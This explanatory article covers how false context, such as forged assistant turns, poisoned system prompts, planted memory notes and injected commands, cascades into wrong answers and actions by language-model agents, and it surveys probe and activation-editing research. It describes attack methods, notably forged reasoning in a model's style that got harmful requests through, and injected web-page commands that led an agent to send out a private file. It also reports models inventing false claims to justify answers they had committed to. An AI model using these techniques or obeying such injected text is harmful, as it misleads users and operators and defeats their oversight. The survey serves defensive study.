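# How False Context Causes Cascading Errors in Language Models

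## What a language model can see of its situation, and who can change it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots, coding assistants and automated office workers all run on such programs. A model draws on two sources of information. The first is its weights, the numbers fixed by training, which hold what Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls "parametric memory". The second is its *context*, which is all the text it receives when it produces its next output. The weights may hold the capital of Peru or the rules of double-entry bookkeeping, but the model depends entirely on its context for information about who is asking today, what it answered a minute ago or what a supplier's latest invoice states.

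Anyone who can write part of the context can therefore give the model false information about its situation. The model may base an answer or action on that information, save it for later or pass it to another model, and each of these steps can cause another error. A *cascade* is a series of errors in which later ones depend on an earlier one.

### Tokens, roles and generation

Software cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, before a model processes it. The University of New Mexico estimates that a token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word contract is about 2,000 tokens. The *context window* is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Windows range from a few thousand tokens to more than a million, and the user's question shares the space with the developer's instructions, earlier messages, documents, saved notes and the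 answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and notes that each response becomes part of a later input. The model therefore rereads its mistakes from one turn in the next. When a conversation outgrows the window, software may drop the oldest messages or replace them with a summary. The model then works from the summary and cannot check it against the original messages unless they are retrieved.

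Inside the model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, which successive layers adjust based on the tokens before it. These numbers, called activations, are the model's *internal representations* of what it has read. Researchers can find recognisable quantities in them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) grouped the activations at one layer by how surprising the latest token was, given the model's earlier predictions, and averaged each group. The averages lay in order along a curve, and this internal measure of surprise influenced how certain the model was about its next token. The paper found a similar curve for the model's uncertainty, but moving the activations along that curve barely changed the output, so a quantity can be readable from the activations without having much effect on what the model does.

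Chat models receive their context as a series of messages, each labelled with a *role* that identifies its source, such as system, user, tool or assistant (the usual label for the model's own earlier output). The *system prompt* contains the developer's instructions for the model's job. Roles differ in authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which every instruction has an authority level, and the model should favour the higher-level instruction when two conflict. Tool outputs, attachments and quoted text have the lowest level. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on an earlier version of the scheme, quotes the default rule that a model must treat instructions inside such text as information. *Prompt injection* is an attack that gets a model to treat text from a source without authority as an instruction from a source that has it.

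OpenAI (2024) specified that the application, not the model, always sets the role label of a message. The label therefore shows the role the application assigned to a piece of text, which may not match the text's actual source. A model can also misjudge the source of a passage regardless of its label, a failure that researchers call role confusion.

Generation goes one token at a time. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, software picks one and appends it, and the calculation runs again on the longer text. For a context *c* and an answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole answer is

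P(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *c*) = P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₙ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The model conditions on everything to the right of each bar. A false statement in *c* appears there in every factor, and a wrong *y*₂ appears there from the third factor onwards. The reasoning text that many current models write before they answer enters in the same way. For an *agent*, a language model that uses tools and acts over several steps, the loop also includes software. The agent writes a request, the software carries it out, and the result joins the context as a new message.

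### Why a model cannot look up what it said before

A model keeps nothing between calls. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) describes conversation as an illusion that the application maintains by resubmitting all the earlier messages with each request. The probability of an output token depends only on the input tokens and the output so far. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's interface for programmers is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full history every time. The developer may also write earlier assistant messages instead of using ones from Claude, Anthropic's model.

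Suppose a model told a user on Monday that an invoice was unpaid, and the application includes that message in a request on Tuesday. In a second request, the model wrote nothing on Monday, but somebody has typed the same sentence in the same place under the assistant label. The two requests contain identical tokens, so the formula gives the same probabilities for both, and no calculation inside the model can identify the message as its own in only one of them.

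That argument covers only identical text. Forged text in a different style contains clues that the model didn't write it. G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 prompts, some written by itself and some by four other chat models. It was clearly less uncertain about the next token when reading its own answers, and the other four models showed the same pattern with theirs. The effect was nearly absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion, and the version of Llama without chat training did not show it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some frontier models, when asked, can identify part of the text inserted in their name, though their success varies greatly with the setting and the wording of the question. These cues come from style and predictability. A log of past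 replies would also settle the case of the copied sentence, but the model doesn't have one.

The software around a model can keep a record of what the model wrote. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, which dates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, describes a cryptographic signature on each block of reasoning. When the application returns a block, Anthropic's service verifies that Claude produced it and returns an error if it has been modified. The service doesn't require this proof for ordinary assistant messages. Claude models newer than the 4.5 generation reject a *prefill*, a final assistant message that the developer begins and the model has to continue, but the developer can still write earlier assistant messages. A beta feature keeps the conversation on Anthropic's side, so the application sends only new content.

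### Eight ways into the context

Past replies are one of several channels through which false context can reach a model. The table lists the main ones, with a mild example of a falsehood for each. A falsehood can misstate who is speaking, what a word means, what happened earlier, what is true, or whether the task is finished.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What a falsehood there can misstate | Example |
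|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The application's developer; an intruder in the application or in a software library it loads | What a word means; what is true; who is speaking | "Overdue" means 90 days late, where the company's rule is 30 |
| User messages | The user; the author of any text the user pastes in | Who is speaking; what happened earlier; what is true | A clerk signs as the finance director |
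| Conversation history | The application that resends it; anyone who can edit the saved copy | What happened earlier; who is speaking; whether the task is finished | An assistant message, which the model never wrote, reports that the totals agree |
| Reasoning text | The model; the developer, where the service accepts edited reasoning | What happened earlier; what is true; whether the task is finished | A line of working treats an unchecked total as checked |
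| Retrieved documents | The author or editor of any file or web page that a search can return | What is true; what a word means | An old price list bears this year's date |
| Tool results | The tool's operator; the author of the data that the tool returns | What is true; whether the task is finished | A payment tool reports success after the bank has refused the transfer |
| Stored memory | The model in earlier sessions; anyone whose text it saved; anyone with access to the store | What happened earlier; what is true; who is speaking | A saved note attributes a supplier's preference to the user |
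| Messages from other agents | The other agent; anyone who can write to that agent's context | Who is speaking; what is true; whether the task is finished | A research agent reports three price quotes and has one |

Some of the people in the second column have no account on the system. A supplier, for example, cannot log in to a customer's agent, but every invoice it sends adds text to the agent's context.

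*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) explains that an email, a document, a memory entry or another agent's message can be trusted or untrusted, depending on the policy of the system that receives it. For example, an assistant might trust email from inside the organisation and distrust email from outside, so the same sentence would meet different restrictions depending on who sent it. The paper adds that labelling content as trusted does not guarantee that it is benign or authorise every instruction in it. How an agent should treat an instruction also depends on what the user asked for. If a document says "Send the completed report to the address below", an agent asked to summarise the document should mention the instruction, while an agent asked to carry out the document's instructions can treat it as a legitimate command.

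### How trust passes from one stage to the next

Most deployed systems put several processing stages between the outside world and the final answer. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) calls it *trust inheritance* when a later component accepts an earlier one's output without checking it independently. For example, a program that extracts text from images passes that text to the language model, and developers often assume the text is neutral. A cache saves an intermediate result and supplies it again later without rechecking it. A connector to an outside service returns a response that shapes the agent's next plan.

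Data can lose its *provenance*, the record of where it came from, as it passes between programs. Suppose a text-recognition program extracts the amount from a scanned invoice, a second program writes a summary, a third files the summary in a database, and a language model answers questions from the database. The amount survives all four stages, but its provenance may be lost at the first. The figure then seems to come from "our database", so someone who would have questioned a stranger's scan has no reason to question it. Memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets a falsehood into an agent's saved notes, exploits the same loss. Chang and colleagues warn that a rule from an untrusted source can come back from memory as trusted guidance.

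Schwarz, working alone, tested commercial models from the outside over three weeks in August and September 2025, so the account of what passes between stages is partly inferred from their outputs. The concept does not depend on those tests, because an engineer can tell from a system's design whether a given stage checks what it receives.

### From a false note to a wrong email

A cascade that begins with an attack has four stages. In *planting*, an attacker places false or misleading content (a *planted falsehood*) where a model will read it. In *adoption*, the model treats the falsehood as true, or as coming from a trusted source. In *propagation*, a later output, action, memory or agent relies on what the model adopted. In *failure*, the system gives an answer or takes an action that its owner would have refused if they had known the facts.

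Suppose a company's agent reads supplier files, maintains the cash forecast and answers routine email. The company owes a paper supplier £40,000 on an invoice dated 1 June, due on 1 July under the contract's 30-day terms. Someone plants a false note in the supplier's file that the terms are now 90 days. This has not yet caused an error. The agent adopts the falsehood when it reads the note while updating its records and enters 30 August as the due date. The falsehood then propagates to the forecast, which takes its dates from those records. The £40,000 drops out of July, and the forecast balance for the end of that month becomes £55,000 instead of the correct £15,000. The system fails when the purchasing manager asks whether a £30,000 order can go ahead in July and the agent, after checking the forecast, emails back that it can. If the manager places and pays for the order, and the company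 also pays the supplier on time, it ends July £15,000 short.

The note was the only source of error. Given a due date of 30 August, £55,000 is the correct balance, and with that balance the order is affordable. A reviewer who checks the forecast's arithmetic, or compares the email with the forecast, will find no mistake. The note also contains no instructions, so a filter that searches incoming text for commands will not catch it. A system may therefore resist prompt injection well and still be vulnerable to a false statement.

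None of these steps is inevitable. The agent might compare the note with the signed contract and ask which one applies. The false terms may have no effect if the only question that month is about the supplier's telephone number. A bookkeeper might notice the missing £40,000 before the email is sent. Timing also matters for repair, because someone who deletes the note after the forecast has run removes the cause but leaves the £55,000 unchanged.

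### Which errors belong to a cascade

Suppose the agent's email also misspells the purchasing manager's name, for a reason unrelated to the note in the supplier's file. Correcting the note and running the task again can help show which mistakes the note caused. The due date, the balance and the advice should change, but if the misspelling recurs, it has another cause. Because generation involves chance, a single rerun proves little, so the comparison needs several runs with the original note and several with the corrected one.

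Unrelated errors also accumulate over a long task, so they can be mistaken for a cascade. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. In a cascade, an error at step 3 makes an error at step 4 more likely. Clustered errors are only weak evidence of this, because a badly scanned document can cause errors at several steps without any one of them causing the next. It is stronger evidence if the later errors disappear when someone corrects the earlier one and changes nothing else.

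Engineers also use "cascade" for an arrangement that saves money. A cheap model answers first, a decision module judges whether the answer is good enough, and only doubtful queries go on to a more expensive model. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) studies attacks on such systems, which it distinguishes from routing in the strict sense, where a router chooses a model before any has answered. Its title refers to "cascade failure", and there is some overlap with cascading errors, since a query never reaches the stronger model if the first stage wrongly accepts a poor answer. But the attacker in its experiments adds optimised text to a query to mislead the cheap model and the decision module. This attack doesn't require a false account of the world or later reasoning that builds on one.

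### One altered system prompt, many altered answers

The note in the supplier's file affects only work involving that supplier. A system prompt normally accompanies every request an application makes, so a falsehood there can affect much more work. *System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) defines the attack by comparing two versions of the prompt. Let *s* be the original system prompt, *s*′ the altered one, and *f*(*s*, *x*) the model's answer to a user's question *x*. The alteration counts as poisoning if there is some set *X* of questions such that *f*(*s*′, *x*) differs from *f*(*s*, *x*) for every *x* in *X*. A single changed answer is enough to meet this definition. In practice, the size of *X* matters more, and it depends on the kind of falsehood.

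The experiments tested three kinds of false context on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of DeepSeek-R1, with tasks ranging from spam detection to finding security flaws in code. Blanket statements had the widest effect. When the system prompt included the claim that the code under review had no vulnerabilities, a model missed vulnerabilities it had found before. Worked examples with wrong answers mainly affected questions that resembled the examples.

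In the third and most instructive kind, the examples reached correct answers by a faulty method, such as comparing two decimals by treating the digits after the point as a whole number. This method gives the right result for 9.7 and 9.8 but makes 7.18 larger than 7.8. Someone who checks only the answers in the system prompt would miss the fault. The attack worked best on the models without built-in reasoning, less well on large reasoning models, and poorly on the small reasoning model. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step did not protect it. In the arithmetic task, only detailed correct steps in the user's message did.

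The false examples were more effective when the prompt included conversation history. Guo and Cai simulated a continuing session by placing the previous five rounds of questions and answers before each new question. In their illustration, the false examples give low scores to cheerful sentences about sunny weather. The attacker then submits a sentence about a picnic on a sunny day, which also scores low. After that, a harmless sentence about a picnic scores low even though it doesn't mention the sun. In this illustration one wrong answer helps produce another, but in most of their results many answers go wrong separately because they share one bad source. Guo and Cai call these attacks "cascading poisoning", but they use the term for degraded answers in general, whether or not one error depends on another.

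The study assumes a strong attacker, because changing a system prompt requires breaking into the application, compromising a software library, intercepting a connection, or getting a victim to install an application that already contains the altered prompt. The models tested are also old, and Guo and Cai grade each attack as highly, partly or not effective without giving success rates. The study is therefore better evidence of how much one source can affect a model's answers than of how often an attack would succeed on a current model. The answers alone also don't show what changed in the model. A model that marks every sentence down because its system prompt tells it to is following an instruction from a source with authority, and may encode the sentence exactly as before. If a model has instead adopted a false rule for comparing decimals, it will apply that rule to numbers the attacker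 never mentioned.

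## Checking whether the model's internal picture has changed

The supplier's note changed the due date that the agent wrote down, but it is less clear what the note changed inside the model. Suppose the context also contained the signed contract. The activations might encode the terms as 90 days, and the model would use those false terms whenever a question involved the contract. Or they might encode the correct 30 days while a later part of the calculation copies 90 days from the note. The forecast would be the same in both cases, but the repair would differ. In the second case, the correct terms are still in the activations, and a better way of reading them out might recover them.

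### Reading a described situation, then editing it

Researchers look for the difference with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal representation. They run the model on many texts for which they already know the property, and record the activations at a chosen layer and token. The model's own weights stay fixed, and only the probe learns. For a yes-or-no property, a typical probe computes

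*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))),

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. In other words, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a probability. Its simplicity is deliberate. A powerful classifier could work out the answer for itself from traces of the text, whereas a weighted sum can do little more than pick out something the model has already computed.

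Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, applied this method to BART and T5, two early language models. Some of their texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Others came from a text-based game about rooms, containers and objects. The beaker texts don't state the final contents, so a reader has to work them out. With T5, the probe got everything right for 75.5 per cent of the beakers and 96.9 per cent of the objects in the game. Assuming that no beaker had changed would have been right for 62.7 per cent of them, which makes the beaker result less impressive. The probe got every fact about a situation right in only 14.3 per cent of the beaker texts and 53.8 per cent of the game texts.

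Li and colleagues then edited the activations. They took two texts with the same opening description, one followed by an instruction to drain the first beaker and the other by an instruction to drain the second. They replaced the first text's activations for the second beaker's description with the matching activations from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but T5 now tended to continue as if they were. The share of next instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 37.9 to 75.4 per cent for T5 and from 20.4 to 57.7 per cent for BART. The researchers had changed only the activations, so this is causal evidence that the models used them. The experiment did not establish whether a model's *mistakes* come from mistakes in this internal state, and researchers still dispute this.

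A model's "internal picture" may be less unified than the phrase suggests. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, using texts about objects in seven boxes. The probes did not find a consistent record of the whole arrangement at the final token, so a researcher who looks in one place may miss information that the model holds elsewhere. High probe accuracy can also be misleading. With 100 possible objects and at most three in a box, a probe that always answers "absent" is right at least 97 per cent of the time.

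A good score therefore shows only that someone can recover the property from the activations. The model may make little use of it, as G. and Lindsey found when moving activations along their uncertainty curve barely changed the output. The probe may also have learned something that only correlates with the property. If the attacked texts in the training data are all longer than the clean ones, a probe that measures length will look like an attack detector. A poor score does not prove that the information is absent, since it may be at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum cannot read.

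### Whose words are these?

The model's internal picture of who is speaking is especially useful to an attacker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates whether the model's activations follow a message's role tag or its writing style.

Tag and style go together in ordinary conversations, so these can't settle the question. Text under a user tag usually sounds like a request, and text under a reasoning tag usually sounds like someone working through a problem. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and placed every passage under each of five tags: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and its final answer. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the probe could learn only how the tags affected the activations. They also added filler text so that the probe couldn't infer the role from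 position. For every token, the trained probe gives each role a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100.

The researchers first tried it on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, generated by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85 per cent on average as its own reasoning with the correct tags, and 83 per cent without any tags. When the researchers put the whole conversation under user tags, the reasoning-style text again scored 85 per cent as the model's own reasoning, and 2 per cent as user text.

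Those figures describe one conversation on one model, but a broader test with 200 conversations and four open-weight models supports the same conclusion. User-style text placed under tool tags still scored between 76 and 88 per cent as user text. The tags had some effect, but a much smaller one than style. The text's tool score was at most about 5 per cent under its correct tags and rose to between 9 and 20 per cent under tool tags.

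To test whether forged reasoning affects behaviour as well as probe scores, Ye and colleagues inserted invented reasoning, written in a style like the target model's, into user messages and web pages. Without the forgery, six OpenAI models had attack success rates between 0 and 4 per cent on a set of 313 harmful requests. With it, the rate exceeded 80 per cent for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and ranged from 17 to 52 per cent for three versions of GPT-5. Three models from other developers were also vulnerable. The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries that gave an absurd reason for complying, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for plausible ones.

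The forgeries' success depended heavily on their style. When the researchers had another model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose with the same argument, the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent. On gpt-oss-20b, the score for how strongly the model represented the forged text as its own reasoning fell from 79 to 29 per cent. On the same model, changing only the sentence structure cut the success rate from 61 to 26 per cent, and replacing a single characteristic two-word phrase cut it to 42 per cent.

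Ye and colleagues tested whether the same confusion explains ordinary attacks on agents, in which a web page contains a command disguised as the user's. They placed one fixed command in 212 text frames. Some frames attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to a tool, and some gave no source. In 1,000 trials, an agent built on gpt-oss-20b tried to summarise web pages that contained the framed command, and the researchers measured how strongly the command itself scored as user text. The agent sent out the private file in 2 per cent of the trials in the lowest-scoring band and 70 per cent of those in the highest.

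### What caused the attacks to succeed

The comparison between styled and rewritten forgeries is causal because the researchers changed the style and kept the argument. Both the attack success rate and the probe's score fell. A rewrite can change more than style, for instance by making a text less insistent, but the attack success rate fell sharply in every model tested.

The rise from 2 to 70 per cent across the agent trials shows only that the user score predicts success. The researchers changed the words around the command, not the score itself, and those words could have affected the score and the outcome separately. For example, an odd-looking frame might lower the score and independently make the agent less likely to follow the command. Ye and colleagues checked one alternative explanation, that frames naming the user are better attacks, by fitting a logistic regression that controlled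 for the role each frame declared. The score still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01, so an increase of 0.1 on the score's scale from 0 to 1 went with about 1.8 times the odds of success. The score is therefore useful as a warning, but to show that the confused representation causes the failure, someone would have to change the representation directly and observe what the agent does.

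Ye and colleagues go further and describe role confusion as the mechanism behind prompt injection. Their experiments establish that style changes both what the activations encode about source and how the model behaves. They infer, plausibly, that the first change causes the second. They probed only open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and measured closed models by behaviour alone. They expect further safety training to teach models to recognise this forgery, so the success rates against GPT-5, a model from August 2025, are weak evidence about current systems. But a differently written forgery could still work if models learn to recognise this one without learning to track sources.

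Role confusion can occur without an attacker. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text near the start of the context scored close to 100 per cent as system text. When the researchers placed a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens into the context, it scored about 5 per cent. The model had apparently learned to associate the system role with the start of the context, which may help explain why developers' instructions lose their priority over a user's.

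### When the context changes what a word stands for

A falsehood can also be about what a word means, as with the system prompt that redefines "overdue" as 90 days late. In *In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how words change meaning, using harmless material. They assigned familiar words such as "apple" and "bird" to the points of a square grid and took random walks across it, always stepping to a neighbouring point. The model received only the resulting sequences of words. If "apple" and "bird" were neighbours on the grid, one would often follow the other, although their ordinary meanings give no reason for this.

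With little context, the representations of the words reflected their ordinary meanings. As the sequences grew longer, the representations reorganised rather suddenly, and words that were neighbours on the grid came to lie near each other in the activations too. But when Park and colleagues used words with a strong existing order, such as the days of the week, the new arrangement appeared in the activations but did not dominate the old one.

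So context can alter what a model's representation of a word encodes without changing the weights, and the altered meaning can coexist with the original. The experiment used long runs of examples, so it doesn't show how far a single sentence in a system prompt would move the representation of "overdue". Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that context-driven shifts in word meaning can also weaken a model's safety training.

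### A false picture or a false answer?

In role confusion the internal picture is wrong, because the activations represent an outsider's text as the model's own. Other researchers have found a correct picture behind a wrong answer. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) built probes that extract whole statements from a model's activations. Given a text in which Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the probes first identify the names and occupations at individual tokens. They then match names to occupations using a part of the activations in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" more than it resembles "physicist", and so recover the statement that Greg works as a nurse.

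Feng and colleagues trained these probes on simple template sentences, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. The researchers then tested them on prompt injections, gender bias and backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker trains into a model). In all three settings, the statements the probes recovered remained faithful to the text when the model's answers did not. The probes covered only a fixed list of properties and relations, so the result may not hold for the messy files an agent works with.

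A faithful representation can also be wrong, because the probes compare the activations with the *context*. If the context's only statement of the supplier's terms is the false note, a faithful representation will encode 90 days. Feng and colleagues give some reason to hope that an injected command leaves the model's record of other facts intact, but no reason to think that the model would detect a planted falsehood.

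In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. In some prompts, they made the examples false by consistently swapping the labels. To see how the answer developed, they converted the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction, using the step that normally turns the last layer's activations into words. In the early layers, accuracy was similar with true and false examples. At a particular depth the two diverged, and accuracy with false examples then declined.

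In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, accuracy averaged 65.5 per cent with correct labels and 37.4 per cent with swapped ones. When the researchers disabled the layers after the sixteenth, accuracy with swapped labels rose to 47.7 per cent. They traced much of the problem to attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some late-layer heads picked up the false labels from similar examples. Removing five of these heads, about 1 per cent of the total, narrowed the accuracy gap between true and false examples by an average of 38.9 per cent over 14 datasets. This part of the evidence is causal because the researchers changed the model's components and the output changed.

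Stopping GPT-J's calculation early recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy, but the same treatment gained less than one percentage point in the larger GPT-NeoX. These results are too weak to establish that the model computed the correct answer and then replaced it. The early layers may do better simply because the false labels have not yet influenced the calculation. It is also unclear whether following the false labels is an error. If every example labels cheerful sentences "negative", a model that does the same may have correctly inferred what the person who wrote the examples wants.

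### Finding the part that controls the action

Both sides of this dispute rely on information that can be read from the model's activations, so it matters whether such information also influences what the model does. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested this for source role in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. In their prompts, the same command appeared either as something the user wanted done or as part of a note the user wanted summarised. They varied quotation marks independently of the command's role, so a probe could not rely on them.

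The probe separated the two roles with an AUROC of 0.924 on the strictest test. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A classifier that used only lengths, positions, punctuation and similar features reached 0.508.

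Yu and colleagues then moved information between activations. They ran the model on a pair of requests, one that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator. Let *h*₁ be the activations for the first request, *h*₂ those for the second, and *d* the direction, scaled to length 1, that separates instructions from data. The edited activations were

*h*′ = *h*₁ + [*d* · (*h*₂ − *h*₁)] *d*.

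The expression in square brackets measures how far apart the two sets of activations are along *d*. Adding that amount changes *h*₁ only along this direction. From layer 8 to layer 16, the edit never changed the model's choice of tool. From layer 18 to layer 22, it changed between 82 and 98 per cent of the choices, whereas swapping everything *except* this direction changed 4 to 7 per cent. A probe could read the role at depths where editing it had almost no effect on the action.

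These edits show that changing the direction can change the action, but they don't show how the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The paired requests also differed in the tool they needed, not in whether the command had authority, so the experiment tests role only indirectly.

Their tests on attacked agents are more directly relevant to role confusion. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks in applications such as email, banking and Slack. Editing the activations just before the agent acted cut the attack success rate from 84.4 to 31.3 per cent in 96 runs, while the same edit at a random token had almost no effect. But the direction for this edit came from comparing hijacked runs with runs in which the agent had resisted. In a larger test on Slack tasks, the attack success rate started at 34.6 per cent. Editing along the direction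 that separated instructions from data left it near that level, while editing along the direction based on hijacked runs reduced it to 21.2 per cent.

This result counts against the simplest version of the role confusion account. If the representation of role directly controlled whether an agent obeyed, editing the role direction should have prevented more attacks. Yu and colleagues used smaller models and a different probe, so their result doesn't refute Ye and colleagues. But it does mean that a role score can predict whether an attack will succeed even when editing the role direction isn't a good way to prevent it.

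The two papers also seem to disagree about whether models represent roles correctly. Differences in their prompts explain much of this. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the user's wording made clear whether the command was authorised, and no text imitated another role. A model may represent roles well under those conditions and still mistake who wrote a text when an outsider's words sound like the user or like the model's own reasoning.

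An edit that works in one setting often fails in another. A direction learned from tool outputs reduced attack success in similar tests from 85.2 to 15.4 per cent, but had little effect on attacks through Slack or stored memory. A fixed direction gave Llama-3.1-8B no protection against attacks designed to get round the edit.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such failures. Across 50 concepts and four model families, it found that an edit works only if the output is sensitive to movement along the chosen direction, the context leaves room for the model to express the concept, and the direction matches how the model represents the concept in that context. When the match was poor, an edit could even suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) found a similar gap during training, when information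 mostly became readable before edits to it became effective. The gap remained in larger models.

Much of the disagreement over whether false context changes a model's internal picture or only its answers arises because studies tested different kinds of falsehood. Text that imitates a trusted source can make the model misrepresent where the text came from. Much of the error from swapped labels seems to arise in later layers, where some components copy the labels. None of these experiments tested a plain false statement like the supplier's note. If the note is the only statement of the terms in the context, the activations have no correct figure to preserve, because training cannot supply the terms of a private contract. If the context also includes the signed contract, the activations could hold both figures, and the answer would depend on which one the later layers used.

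### When a probe recognises the conversation instead of the attack

A probe can serve as an alarm with little extra computation because it reuses calculations the model already performs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, October 2026) notes that Anthropic runs such probes on tool outputs across many of its products. The paper's own experiments were on open models and revealed a flaw in the usual way of training and testing these probes.

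The usual method trains probes on positive examples from moments when an agent has just read an injected command, and negative examples from other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups also tend to occur at different points in the conversation, and an injection makes the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier to seven numbers describing position and text length, without any access to the model. It reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

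They then built fairer comparisons. A *clean twin* is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A *look-alike* has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also inserted harmless instructions for human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table gives the median share that the probes flagged across six open models at the default threshold. The retrained version's training data included clean twins and look-alikes as negative examples and some plain-text attacks as positive ones.

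| Probe and setting | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Real attacks in plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training, familiar applications | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Retrained, familiar applications | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| Usual training, new applications | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| Retrained, new applications | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the usual probes scored a real injection attack higher than its clean counterpart 87 per cent of the time, and retraining raised this to 98 per cent. But before retraining, the probes also flagged most harmless cases, a problem that the original test score did not reveal. Retraining fixed much of this in familiar applications. In new ones, the retrained probes missed many plain-text attacks, and their performance varied from model to model. Kale and Vishwanath did not test attackers who know about the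 probe and try to evade it.

This criticism applies less to the role probes of Ye and colleagues, because they were trained on identical passages at controlled positions. Yu and colleagues also checked that length, position and punctuation could not explain their result. Neither precaution rules out every other explanation. In the agent trials, for example, the text frames differed in many ways besides the role they declared, but the regression accounted only for the declared role.

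### What someone outside the model can infer

Users of a commercial model usually see only its text, so they cannot train a probe. Asking the model what it believes is a poor substitute. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* lists unreliable self-reports among the problems in measuring a model's beliefs, and a planted falsehood may affect the model's explanation as well as its answer.

Controlled changes to the input are more informative. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) compares an agent's actions when the input contains the full situation, only the decisive information, only the surrounding material, or decisive information from a different case. For the cash forecast, a tester could remove the supplier's note, present it alone, or replace it with a note about another supplier. If the due date changes when the note changes, but not when other details do,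 the agent is relying on the note. If a note about another supplier also changes the date, the agent isn't checking which supplier the note is about.

Questions that the attacker did not anticipate can show how widely the agent applies the falsehood. The tester might ask which invoices are payable in July, or whether a reminder from the supplier on 10 July is justified. If the agent assumes 90 days in both answers, it is treating the note as true in general. If only the due date changes, the effect is narrower, and the agent may have just copied the figure. Rewriting the note in a different style, with the same content, tests whether the note's influence depends on its style. Ye and colleagues used this comparison on closed models, without access to their activations.

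Such tests cannot identify the internal cause. If an agent obeys a command in a web page, it may have represented the command as the user's, or represented it correctly as web content and obeyed anyway. Ye and colleagues noted this limitation in earlier behavioural studies and built probes because of it. Repeated runs with the original and the corrected note can still show whether the July balance depends on the note.

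## Following a falsehood through one line of reasoning

Suppose the agent with the false supplier note writes out its reasoning before telling the purchasing manager that the company can afford the order. It writes the due date, then the July balance, then its conclusion. The attacker wrote none of these lines, but each relies on the one above it.

### Why generated text becomes evidence

During training, a model learns to predict how texts continue, and in most human writing the beginning helps predict the rest. An article that opens by calling a bridge unsafe usually goes on to give reasons, and a page of careful algebra usually stays careful. The model applies these regularities to its own sentences because it conditions on them as it does on any other text.

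An early error can lead to a wrong answer even when the arithmetic that follows is correct, as in the due date example. It can also lead the model to generate arguments that support the error. A context with many mistakes can act as a set of examples, making another mistake more likely even when the next step doesn't use the earlier results.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) described the second of these effects, commitment, in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with at least one false claim. When the researchers presented the mistakes separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its own and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent, so lack of knowledge does not fully explain them. The models had committed to an answer and then produced claims to fit it, which Zhang and colleagues called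 hallucination snowballing. The result is now mostly of historical interest because many current models reason before they answer, though they can still commit to an answer early in their reasoning.

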